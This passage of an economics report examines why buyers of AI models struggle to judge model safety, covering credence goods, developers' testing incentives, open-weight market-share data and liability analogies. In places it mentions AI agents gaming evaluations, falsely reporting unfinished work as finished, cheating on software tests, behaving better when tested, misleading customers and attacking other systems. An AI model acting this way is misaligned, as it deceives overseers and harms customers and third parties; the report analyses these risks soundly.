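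Quality is also expensive in the example, whereas the earlier rough estimate put the cost of testing at 28 cents per million tokens for a widely used model, even on generous assumptions. If the tested model cost only $1.28 to supply, its developer could sell it for $4 and make a good profit. The developer would stay in the market, but could earn 28 cents more per sale by dropping the tests, as long as buyers didn't notice. So AI developers are more likely to test too little than to stop offering tested models altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more safety results than most developers and still sell a great deal at high prices, though their customers may be paying mainly for ability.

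When buyers can't see a model's quality, they can also undervalue a well-behaved model from an unknown developer. They treat it as average at best, and the developer may not be able to afford the tests that would show it is better.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment on how people choose in a market like this. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and could either decide alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct, but the systems changed every round, so without labels they could learn only how common lemons were. They learned little about this, overestimating the number of lemons when there were three in ten and underestimating it when there were six or nine.

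Showing participants an accuracy score for each system helped, even though a third of the lemons also had high scores. With three lemons in ten systems, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right out of every ten. With six lemons the gain was 0.8, and with nine there was no clear gain. The gain shrank because lemons made up more of the high-scoring systems, rising from one in eight with three lemons to three in four with nine. Benchmark scores are probably also a less useful guide to behavior when many badly behaved models score well. The participants weren't professional buyers, though, and couldn't get to know a seller over time, as firms can.

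### Quality that stays unclear after use

Economists sort products by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of clothes, which people can judge before buying, and wine, which they can judge only after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods, which remain hard to judge even after use. Car repair is a typical case, because the driver can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

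A language model belongs to all of these groups. A firm can compare prices before it buys, and it learns within weeks whether the model writes decent summaries. But the firm may use the model for years without learning how it behaves in rare situations.

Even fairly common misconduct can stay hidden. Suppose an insurer's model marks one claim file in 200 as checked without opening it, and one in 20 of those unopened files contains a problem. Only one file in 4,000 would lead to a mistake that anyone could notice. An insurer that handles 10,000 files a year would see two or three such mistakes a year, and its staff probably make more than that.

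A failure that does come to light can have many causes. An improper payment might result from the model's own behavior, vague instructions, a host that compressed the model, an instruction hidden in an invoice, or an employee who approved everything without looking. The insurer may rewrite its instructions without ever suspecting the model, or replace a good model when the instructions were at fault.

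Evidence from other credence goods suggests that sellers take advantage of customers who can't judge what they are getting. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) cites a study of the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives. It also cites an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the route on significantly longer detours.

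In these cases the seller supplies too much, whereas the concern with AI is that developers test too little. The problem in both is that the customer depends on the seller's own assessment. A mechanic diagnoses the fault and then sells the repair, and a developer that writes its own system card assesses the model it sells.

Competition doesn't necessarily solve this. In Chiu and Karni's model, two repair shops compete for the same customers and some fraud always remains, but the model assumes reputation plays no role. Chiu and Karni report that *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) identifies conditions under which competition does eliminate fraud. One is that customers can verify which service they received. Independent tests would let AI buyers do roughly the same.

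### Harm to other people

A firm that knew exactly how a model behaves could still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. If an insurer's model wrongly rejects valid claims, the claimants lose the money. If a model attacks another company's systems during a task, that company has to repair the damage. The firm that chose the model counts only the share of these losses that it bears itself.

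Bearing only part of the harm adds to the information problem. In the base example, a safer model is worth $500,000 a year to everyone combined. A firm that bears 20% of the harm and also estimates the extra risk at 0.1% instead of 0.5% would pay at most $20,000 a year for the safer model, or 4% of its total value.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Victims of these harms are also the least likely to complain to the right firm.

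Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models the difference between misbehavior that hurts a firm and misbehavior that hurts everyone. Each firm gives an AI agent an amount of computing capacity, A. The agent can divert part of it, d, to something the owner doesn't want, such as passing an evaluation without solving the actual problem. It chooses d to maximize

**m · Π(A − d) + f(d)**

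where Π is the firm's profit from the remaining capacity, f is the agent's reward from the unwanted task, and m is the fraction of profit that the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster affecting the whole economy. The more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier the disaster.

Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then adds more to profit, and because profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent has more reason to do that work.

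The risk of a shared disaster weakens this restraint. If a disaster would destroy half of all output and its probability rises from zero to 10%, m falls from 1 to 0.95. Useful work is then worth 5% less to the agent, while its reward for cheating stays the same. Each firm also ignores its own small contribution to the risk because it bears only a tiny part of the loss.

In the model, firms also have too little incentive to spend money on checking their agents. A firm's checks lower the risk for all other firms, but those firms don't pay for them. If all firms check more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms could still make people better off by together moving a little spending from AI capacity to checking.

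The model assumes that the agent cares about its firm's profit, which may not be true of real agents. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values, and at their central estimates the shared risk added little to misbehavior. This is weak evidence, because nobody has measured most of these parameters.

### What developers gain from testing

A developer's reward for making a model safer depends on how much more the firms that buy it will pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells to several competing firms. The developer decides how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the firms pay for accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking.

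The developer still benefits from safety, because firms will pay more for a model that causes fewer accidents. But it pays for all of its own safety work and gets only part of the gain. If firms pay by subscription and also do some training themselves, the developer's investment is about

**φ^(1/(1−ρ))**

times the amount that would maximize the whole industry's profit. Here φ is the developer's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carries over to the firms' tasks, both between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, the developer invests only about a quarter of that amount.

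In this case the firms make up the difference, so the finished products are equally safe. The total cost is higher, though, because each firm pays separately for work the developer could have done once. Competition also encourages safety, since a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

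If firms only use open-weight models as a threat in bargaining, the developer charges less but does the same amount of safety work. If they adopt such a model, total safety investment is generally lower, because no developer does the shared work. That result assumes open-weight developers add no further safety training, but some do.

Tsoy's results are fairly encouraging about ordinary mistakes, but they depend on firms knowing how much safety training reduces their accident costs. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophic risks. Firms could therefore still pay too little attention to hidden failures and harm to strangers.

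Developers also compete on speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes earlier theoretical models of this pressure. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources toward speed.

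Developers may still restrain themselves if the danger to them is large enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. According to Gan's summary, the firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities. But a disaster in this model threatens both firms, and a developer has much less to fear from a flaw that mainly hurts its customers' customers.

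*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested some of this with people playing a game. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The rules made the unsafe option faster, so the experiment can't show how much time real developers save by skipping tests. Competition doesn't eliminate testing, as OpenAI's long search for jailbreaks shows.

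### Reputation, repeat business and large customers

Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies for hidden quality, because disappointed customers can stop buying the brand. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analyze markets where only the threat of losing customers enforces promises. AI developers have well-known names and sell to the same firms month after month, so they have a lot to lose if customers leave.

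Suppose a developer could save $10 million by skipping tests but would lose $300 million in future profit if customers found out that its model behaved badly as a result. Skipping the tests is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below about 3%. For a small developer with $20 million to lose, it is profitable if the chance is below 50%. Reputation is therefore the strongest deterrent for large developers with profitable customers, provided those customers learn about failures.

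Customers could learn far more together than any of them learns alone. If 1,000 firms used a model that had a 0.5% chance of failing seriously at each firm each year, they would have about five serious failures a year between them. But a firm has little reason to publicize its own failure, so the other 999 may never hear about it. A buyer can also infer less from the developer's name when another company has retrained or compressed the model, or when the buyer doesn't know which model its software uses.

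Large customers can do their own tests. In the base example, testing for rare failures cost $100,000 a year, which was as much as the firm could save by doing it. A firm with ten times the size and expected harm could avoid $1 million a year in losses for the same $100,000. Smaller customers also benefit if the developer responds by fixing the model for everyone. However, a large firm will mostly test for failures that would cost it money, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than afterward.

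### Which failures the market should handle

Buyers probably exert less pressure over failures they rarely see or don't pay for. By contrast, if a coding agent keeps reporting unfinished work as finished, the firm pays for the wasted tokens and for the employees who clean up. That gives the firm good reason to switch to a model that causes less trouble, even if it knows nothing about alignment.

| Failure | Who bears most of the harm | Would the firm notice? | Pressure from buyers |
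| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Often reports unfinished work as finished | The firm | Yes, in routine checks | Strong |
| Cheats on the firm's software tests | The firm | Usually, once the software fails | Fairly strong |
| Very rarely deletes data or sends money without permission | The firm | Yes, but probably only after years of use | Weak |
| Misleads the firm's customers | Customers | Only if they complain | Weak |
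| Attacks another company's systems | That company | Perhaps, if the victim traces the attack | Weak, unless the firm has to pay |
| Fails in the same way at thousands of firms | The public | Only afterward | Very weak |

Progress on the failures in the first two rows doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A developer that responds to complaints will fix what customers notice, but those fixes may not change how the model behaves when nobody is checking.

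Some misbehavior can profit the buyer. An insurer whose model rejects valid claims may see its costs fall and conclude that the model is doing well. A dishonest firm might even prefer a model like Kimi K2.5 because it follows its deployer's harmful instructions more readily than rival American models do.

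## What the data show about which models firms choose

In the week of November 23, 2026, open-weight models processed 78% of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), but accounted for only a little over a quarter of spending there. In August, 6.4% of the US firms in Ramp's data that paid for AI used a gateway such as OpenRouter or a similar platform. Cheap open-weight models can therefore look dominant or niche, depending on the figure.

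These sources group models as open or closed, or as Chinese or American, rather than by how much safety testing they have had, and both groupings can mislead. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Those firms count as customers of a closed American developer, even though SpaceXAI failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. A US government agency has tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking and misuse, but a firm that rents it is counted as using an open Chinese model.

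### Share of tokens

Chinese models processed 4.5% of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From February 8, 2026 their share stayed above 30% every week, and by early July it had peaked at 46%, according to Quartz (2026). *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) puts the share at 58% by mid-July, but that figure deserves less weight because the article is an investor's opinion piece and gives no source for it.

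Across all of OpenRouter's customers, the open-weight share rose from 31% in the week of December 1, 2025 to 78% a year later. A few models can change this share a lot. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion of the platform's 172 trillion tokens in one October week, 60% more than the week before.

Token counts also give agents a lot of weight. In October, the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 54% of spending and 21% of requests.

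Vercel's gateway serves companies that build applications, and its first index covered more than 200,000 teams. Vercel counts only production traffic, or requests from applications already in use. The April to July figures below come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026).

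| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70% for the first time.

Much of the change in July happened in consumer personal assistants. Google's share of tokens in that category fell by more than half in a month, while DeepSeek's more than tripled. Users of those assistants probably didn't choose the new model and may not have known about it.

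Constellation Research, in *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, warns against treating this one gateway as the whole market. A third gateway, from the data-software company Databricks, shows a smaller open-weight share but the same direction. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that in anonymized Databricks traffic from thousands of enterprises, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. If that's right, the shift has spread well beyond startups.

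The customers of all three companies chose a service that makes it easy to change models. Firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic mostly don't appear in the data, so these shares are probably higher than in the market as a whole.

### Share of spending

Open-weight models have gained less in spending than in tokens because they are cheap. Their shares of tokens and spending on OpenRouter in November imply that a token from a closed model cost about eight times as much on average. A quarter of spending is still a large increase from summer 2025, when Nagle and Yue found that open models earned about 4% of the platform's revenue.

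Surveys of larger companies show no such change. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending, puts open-source models at 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. The polling firm Morning Consult ran the survey for Menlo in September. It covered 400 US decision-makers who together controlled more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The same article gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19% of tokens works out to 4.2% of spending, which is consistent with Menlo's figure.

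Chinese models receive 89% of American companies' open-source spending, according to the article's headline. Open-source models account for 4% of what firms spend on renting models, so the Chinese share of the total is about 3.6%. Moonshot's Kimi receives 61% of the open-source money and DeepSeek 15%, although DeepSeek has the most-used model on OpenRouter. Kimi K3 costs several times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, which could explain part of the gap in spending.

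Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, found that 55% of this spending went to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in OpenAI, found a larger share for OpenAI in its January 2026 survey of large companies, by Wang and colleagues. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. Menlo's figures for 2025 were 27% for OpenAI and 40% for Anthropic.

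In each survey, the company that the investor had backed came first. The results could differ without bias, because a16z surveyed only very large companies and the two investors may define spending differently. But neither survey is a good basis for ranking OpenAI against Anthropic. Ramp's October data show the two much closer, with 44.8% of US businesses paying Anthropic and 40.6% paying OpenAI. Both surveys found that large companies spend little on open models. More than a third of the companies in the a16z survey said they preferred closed models, and that preference was growing.

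Comparing Menlo's totals across years is also risky. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated 2024 spending at $11.5 billion, but the 2026 edition puts it at $8.5 billion. The 2025 edition also left out payments to companies that run models for others, such as Fireworks AI, and many firms pay for open-weight models this way.

### Share of firms

Ramp counts each firm equally, whether it spends $50 or $5 million a month on AI. Its data cover card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US companies (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*). The sample leans toward technology companies and leaves out large enterprises that manage spending through other vendors, such as American Express.

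Ramp counts payments to platforms that offer both open-weight and closed models, because it can't see which model a firm uses. The share of AI-spending firms that used such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 6.4% in August. The August users made up 3.6% of all firms in the data. Ramp found that firms buying AI for the first time still bought from the American developers.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that firms on these platforms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-spending firm. Of these firms, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They seem to be adding cheap models to expensive ones rather than switching, and firms that take on a second vendor also tend to keep the first.

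Ramp thinks the true share of firms using open-weight models is lower than 6.4%, because some firms use the platforms only for closed models. But it could be higher, because Ramp's method misses firms that run open-weight models on their own computers, rent them through a large cloud provider or get them inside another product. For example, the coding company Cursor has built on a Chinese open-weight model, and Ramp would see only a customer's payment to Cursor.

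### How the figures fit together

In an invented market of 1,000 firms, 950 use only expensive models, and the other 50, all heavy users, also run agents on cheap ones. Expensive models cost $1 per million tokens and cheap ones cost $0.10.

| Per month | Tokens, expensive models | Tokens, cheap models | Spending, expensive models | Spending, cheap models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 950 ordinary firms | 950 billion | 0 | $950,000 | $0 |
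| 50 heavy users | 100 billion | 1,050 billion | $100,000 | $105,000 |
| Total | 1,050 billion | 1,050 billion | $1,050,000 | $105,000 |

Cheap models account for 50% of tokens, 9% of spending and 5% of firms. If the heavy users double their agents' workload, cheap models reach 67% of tokens and 17% of spending, although no firm has switched and the expensive models have lost no business. At a gateway that mainly served the 50 heavy users, the cheap models' share would be even higher, at 91% of tokens.

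The real sources differ in much the same way:

| Source | Who is counted | Latest figure | What skews it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRouter | Gateway customers worldwide | Open-weight models: 78% of tokens, about a quarter of spending | Many startups and agents |
| Vercel | Application makers | Open-weight models: over 70% of tokens in October's index; 14% of spending in August | Customers who want to switch easily |
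| Databricks | Thousands of enterprises | Open-weight models: 30.9% of tokens | Only traffic through its own gateway |
| Menlo Ventures | 400 US decision-makers | Open-source models: 19% of usage, 4% of spending | Invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 very large companies | OpenAI: 56% of model spending | a16z invests in OpenAI and OpenRouter |
| Ramp | Over 70,000 US firms | 6.4% of AI-spending firms use platforms with open-weight models | Leans toward technology; can't see the model |

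Token counts are probably more useful than firm counts for estimating how much harm a badly behaved model could do, since more work gives it more chances to fail. But one firm's agents can use billions of tokens on a single harmless task. Ramp's figure is better for estimating how many companies have faced the choice, and it suggests that most haven't.

### The $24.8 billion that firms didn't save

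In summer 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though a cheaper open model with better benchmark scores was often available. Nagle and Yue estimated how much money firms could have saved by switching.

They took each closed model in each week from June to August and looked for open models that cost less and scored higher on a given benchmark. If there were several, they chose among them in three ways, taking the one with the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of score to price. They then moved all of the closed model's use to the chosen open model:

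**saving = tokens × (price of closed model − price of open model)**

Closed models with no better and cheaper alternative kept their users. Nagle and Yue repeated the calculation for four benchmarks. Three test graduate-level science, general knowledge and programming, and the fourth is based on users' votes on which of two answers they prefer.

Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than the open model Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher and cost less. Qwen scored 75% on the science test and 52% on programming, compared with 67% and 46% for GPT-4.1. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, so a firm using a billion tokens a month would have paid $180 instead of $2,000.

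The median saving was 70.6% of all spending on the platform, with a range of 57.4% to 80.0%. To extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue took Menlo's estimate of the market's size for the first half of 2025 and assumed exponential growth, which gave $35.1 billion for the year. Multiplying this by 70.6% gives their preferred estimate of $24.8 billion in forgone savings. Other estimates of the market's size and the saving rate give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

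Nagle and Yue's dollar figure is probably too high. Menlo's 2026 report puts all business spending on deployed AI in 2025, including applications, at $33 billion, which is less than Nagle and Yue assumed for rented models alone. Half of that, $16.5 billion, went to the frontier developers. If this is closer to the right base, the same method gives about $12 billion.

The percentage has problems too. The method assumes that the new model would use as many tokens as the old one, although models that reason at length often need more. It also matches models on one benchmark at a time, so it can switch programmers from a model they like to one that is better at science questions. And Nagle and Yue note that firms could have made some of the savings without open models, by moving to newer, cheaper closed ones.

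On the other hand, OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most firms to try open models, so Nagle and Yue argue that other firms neglect open models even more. In a separate regression that held price and benchmark scores fixed, open models also had 63% to 88% less use than closed ones, though the result was not statistically significant in some versions.

The study measures the saving, S, in the buyer's rule, but not the cost of switching or the firm's share of any extra harm. It counts lost quality only if a benchmark detects it. Nagle and Yue warn that closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, possibly including safety and alignment.

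### Do firms pay for trust, or had they not looked?

Firms may have had good reasons to turn down the savings, such as finding closed models more reliable, wanting an established company to hold responsible if something went wrong, or judging that switching would cost too much. They may also never have done the calculation. Nagle and Yue suggest that some firms were unaware of newer models, while others felt safer with a famous name. Some organizations they talked to believed that a Chinese model could pass their data to foreign agents even when it ran on local computers. The study couldn't measure how much each reason mattered.

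If firms were mainly paying for trust in how a model behaves, they would have switched to less-scrutinized models slowly, and mostly after someone published good test results. If they just hadn't looked at alternatives, they would have switched once their bills rose and they started looking, whether or not anyone had tested those models.

The timing in 2026 fits the second explanation better. The open-weight share on Vercel nearly tripled between April and June, before CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 on July 8. According to Quartz, Vercel's Harpreet Arora told CNBC that in GLM-5.2's first full week, the number of customers using it grew about 80-fold and its daily tokens about 27-fold. Many of those customers were presumably just trying the model, and growth from almost nothing always looks dramatic, but they started using it before the tests were published, when it was still a less-scrutinized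 model.

DeepSeek is a similar case. Its models did poorly in the most prominent government tests of their security, CAISI's from September 2025. DeepSeek still went from under 1% of Vercel's tokens in April 2026 to second place in July. The models in use by then were newer than the ones CAISI had tested, so firms may have expected them to be better. Firms may also have used them for tasks where hijacking hardly mattered.

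Cost led some firms to consider other models. The AI startup Lindy moved all its Claude requests to DeepSeek, and its chief executive, Flo Crivello, expected the switch to save millions of dollars within months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said US companies used to prioritize adopting AI regardless of the model but had become more careful about cost.

In 2025, some firms may have turned down open models that scored better on benchmarks because they knew the models failed at their actual work, rather than out of trust or inattention. Nagle and Yue's benchmarks mostly tested single answers, not long agent tasks. According to OpenRouter, only a few developers had models that could handle such tasks in early 2026, and open-weight models became good enough later that year.

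The shift also involved less switching than one might infer from the percentages. Between the first week of December 2025 and the last full week of November 2026, OpenRouter's weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens. Use of open-weight models rose from about 1.7 trillion to 195 trillion tokens a week, but use of closed models also rose roughly 15-fold, from about 3.7 trillion to 55 trillion. Most of the growth in open-weight use came from new work, much of it done by agents, where it is easiest to choose a different model because there is little to move.

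Trust may still help explain why some work stayed with closed models, and that work still brings in most of the money. But some of the distrust that held open models back had little to do with how they behave. Menlo Ventures (2025) listed firms' reluctance to use Chinese companies' APIs among the reasons open-source models had stopped gaining ground, along with weaker performance and the difficulty of running them. A firm can avoid those APIs by renting the same model from an American host.

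Firms' choices in 2026 suggest that they had no strong general preference for well-tested models, at least for cheap, high-volume work. They may prefer such models for difficult or sensitive work, but the developers with the most safety results also have the best models, so we can't tell from the data whether firms chose those models for their testing or their quality.

### What buyers say matters to them

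When Menlo asked organizations in 2024 why they moved to a new model, the most common reason was security and safety considerations, named by 46% (quoted in Willison, 2024). Price followed at 44%, performance at 42% and expanded capabilities at 41%. In Menlo's 2025 figures, performance came first at 61%, while price was at 36% and security and compliance at only 22%.

The answer categories changed between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, so the results don't show that firms stopped caring about safety within a year. The 2024 category, "security and safety", could cover a model that gives dangerous advice, while the 2025 category, "security and compliance", sounds more like access controls and data protection law. A respondent who worried about a model's honesty in 2025 might not have chosen it. The two surveys also reached different people, and the four answers from 2024 were so close together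 that their order means little.

Stated reasons don't reliably show why firms chose a model. Managers give up nothing by saying that safety matters, and one who switched to save money may still prefer to mention security. Neither survey asked specifically about alignment properties, so even the 46% can't be read as demand for them.

### What nobody has measured

Token and spending data don't show what is at stake in a task. A thousand tokens used to write a joke count the same as a thousand used to approve a payment. Ramp's new figures on spending by department come closest to showing this. Customer support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks this work suits cheaper and faster models. If a model misleads people in this work, customers bear much of the harm.

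The largest gap in these sources is that they don't show whether evidence about alignment has ever changed a purchase. That would require knowing what the buyer read, which models it compared and what it would otherwise have bought, and none of the sources records any of this.

The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was a rough test of whether businesses would stop paying OpenAI after an incident. According to Ramp, the share of US businesses paying OpenAI was 39.5% in June, 39.8% in August and 40.6% in October, so any cancellations were too few to show in these figures. Firms may have used OpenAI less without canceling, or OpenAI might have grown faster without the incident. Buyers may also have seen the incident as weak evidence about the products they were using.

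The evidence that a safety measure can drive customers away is slightly better. Сизов quotes Kharazian, who blames the weak uptake of Fable 5 partly on data-retention requirements, which supported Anthropic's safety monitoring.

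## Liability for harm caused by a chosen model

A firm is liable for a harm if the law makes it compensate the victims. Liability gives a firm a reason to care how a model behaves, even if the firm has never read a system card. In the buyer's rule, liability raises the borne share, b.

In the base example, switching is no longer profitable once the firm bears more than $450,000 a year of the expected harm, or 90% of it. A share that high is hard to reach, because victims have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm, sue and win. If the law makes the firm liable for all the harm but victims recover their losses only one time in five, the firm bears 20% of it.

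### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets the required care at the level that minimizes

**x + p(x) · L**

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if one happens.

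For a firm adopting a new model, care could mean testing for rare failures. If such tests cost the firm in the base example another $100,000 a year and cut the extra risk from 0.5% to 0.2%, they would be worth doing, because they would avoid $300,000 of expected harm a year. A firm that is strictly liable for all the harm would lose $50,000 a year if it switched without testing but gain $150,000 if it tested, so it would still move to the cheaper model, but only after testing it.

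A negligence rule can also lead the firm to test, but a firm that has taken enough care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. In the example, other people would bear $200,000 of expected harm a year. Firms may therefore use risky models more than they should, even if each firm is careful.

### Firms that can't pay

Shavell's main subject is parties that cannot pay for all the harm they do. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

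If the firm in the base example has $30 million in assets, a $100 million failure can cost it at most $30 million. This lowers its expected cost from $500,000 to $150,000 a year, so it gains $300,000 by switching, even if every victim sues and wins. Liability would stop the untested switch only at firms with more than $90 million in assets.

The table shows what the firm gains per year by switching, with and without the extra tests.

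| Rule and assets | Without tests | With tests | Firm's best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, over $100 million | −$50,000 | $150,000 | Test |
| Strict liability, $30 million | $300,000 | $290,000 | Don't test |
| Negligence, $30 million | $300,000 | $350,000 | Test |

The tests save the smaller firm only $90,000 of its own expected losses under strict liability, which is less than they cost, but $150,000 under negligence, because they free it from liability altogether. Shavell found the same advantage for negligence in general, but his model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. The later *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care when care costs money, as testing does. The ranking in the table therefore depends on its numbers and on courts agreeing that these tests were enough.

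A large company can limit its losses by putting a risky AI service into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell discusses several remedies, including making parent companies liable, regulating safety directly and threatening criminal penalties. Another remedy is to require insurance for harm beyond a firm's assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out firms with few assets.

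### Workplace deaths

Workers' compensation is probably the best evidence that making firms pay for harm can prevent it. US employers pay for workplace injuries through insurance, whether or not they were at fault. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work. They estimated from the relationship between benefits and death rates that deaths would rise by more than 20% without the system. Other differences between workplaces could explain part of that relationship, because the study was not an experiment.

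Workers' compensation works partly because an employer with a high accident rate pays higher premiums, as Econlib's *Job Safety* explains. Injured workers also know they are hurt and who employs them, and they don't have to prove the employer was careless. By contrast, if a model wrongly rejects someone's insurance claim, that person may not know a model was involved.

Employers also have to pay workers more for dangerous jobs. Econlib puts this extra pay at about $245 billion a year in 2004 dollars, or 5% of all US wages. Strangers harmed by an AI agent have no agreement with the firm that runs it to pay them for the risk, so liability would have to provide more of the firm's incentive to prevent harm.

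Some employers avoid higher insurance premiums by describing dangerous jobs as safer ones. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used accident investigations to identify tasks outside workers' official duties. When new laws raised insurance costs, employers paid workers more for the risk of death in these tasks, which suggests that firms were misclassifying jobs. A firm could similarly describe an AI agent that approves payments as an assistant that only recommends them.

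### Oil spills

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act makes the responsible party strictly liable for cleanup costs and damages, up to a limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*.

Jin (2015) gives the limit on shipowners' liability as $1,200 per gross ton and notes that one large spill can do billions of dollars of damage. Under that limit, the owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would owe at most $120 million for a $2 billion spill, or 6% of the damage. But the limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or broke a safety rule, which gives owners a strong reason to follow the rules. State laws, which often set no limit, could increase the amount owed.

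*Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (National Research Council, 1998) reports that less oil was spilled than in earlier five-year periods. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of liability from that of other changes, including the double hulls that the act also began requiring. A few spills of over a million gallons also dominate the totals, so a few years without a disaster can look like a trend.

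Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem* reported that shipowners around the world were looking for ways to shield their assets from liability, and that some of these methods could make spills more likely. An association of tanker owners had warned that single-ship companies with few assets would replace larger and more responsible carriers. Shavell described this problem, which could also arise if large companies left risky AI work to small contractors.

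### Small aircraft

Making producers pay for harm can lead to more accidents, as the case of small aircraft shows. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and attributes a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise. Pilots kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25–35% from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

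In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used this age limit to study how owners and pilots responded. Tabarrok reports in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) that accidents were about 13.6% less likely once the manufacturer could no longer be sued. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier, so the result doesn't show whether liability makes new designs safer.

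The AI equivalent of a homebuilt plane could be an open-weight model that a firm has retrained itself. If liability raised prices only at developers that courts can reach, some firms would switch to models from developers beyond the courts' reach, and those models might have had less testing. Making the developer pay for all the harm could also leave the firm with little reason to limit what its agent may do without approval. These effects are a good reason to hold both the developer and the firm responsible, but the aircraft studies don't show how to divide the cost between them.

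### Europe's rules for defective software

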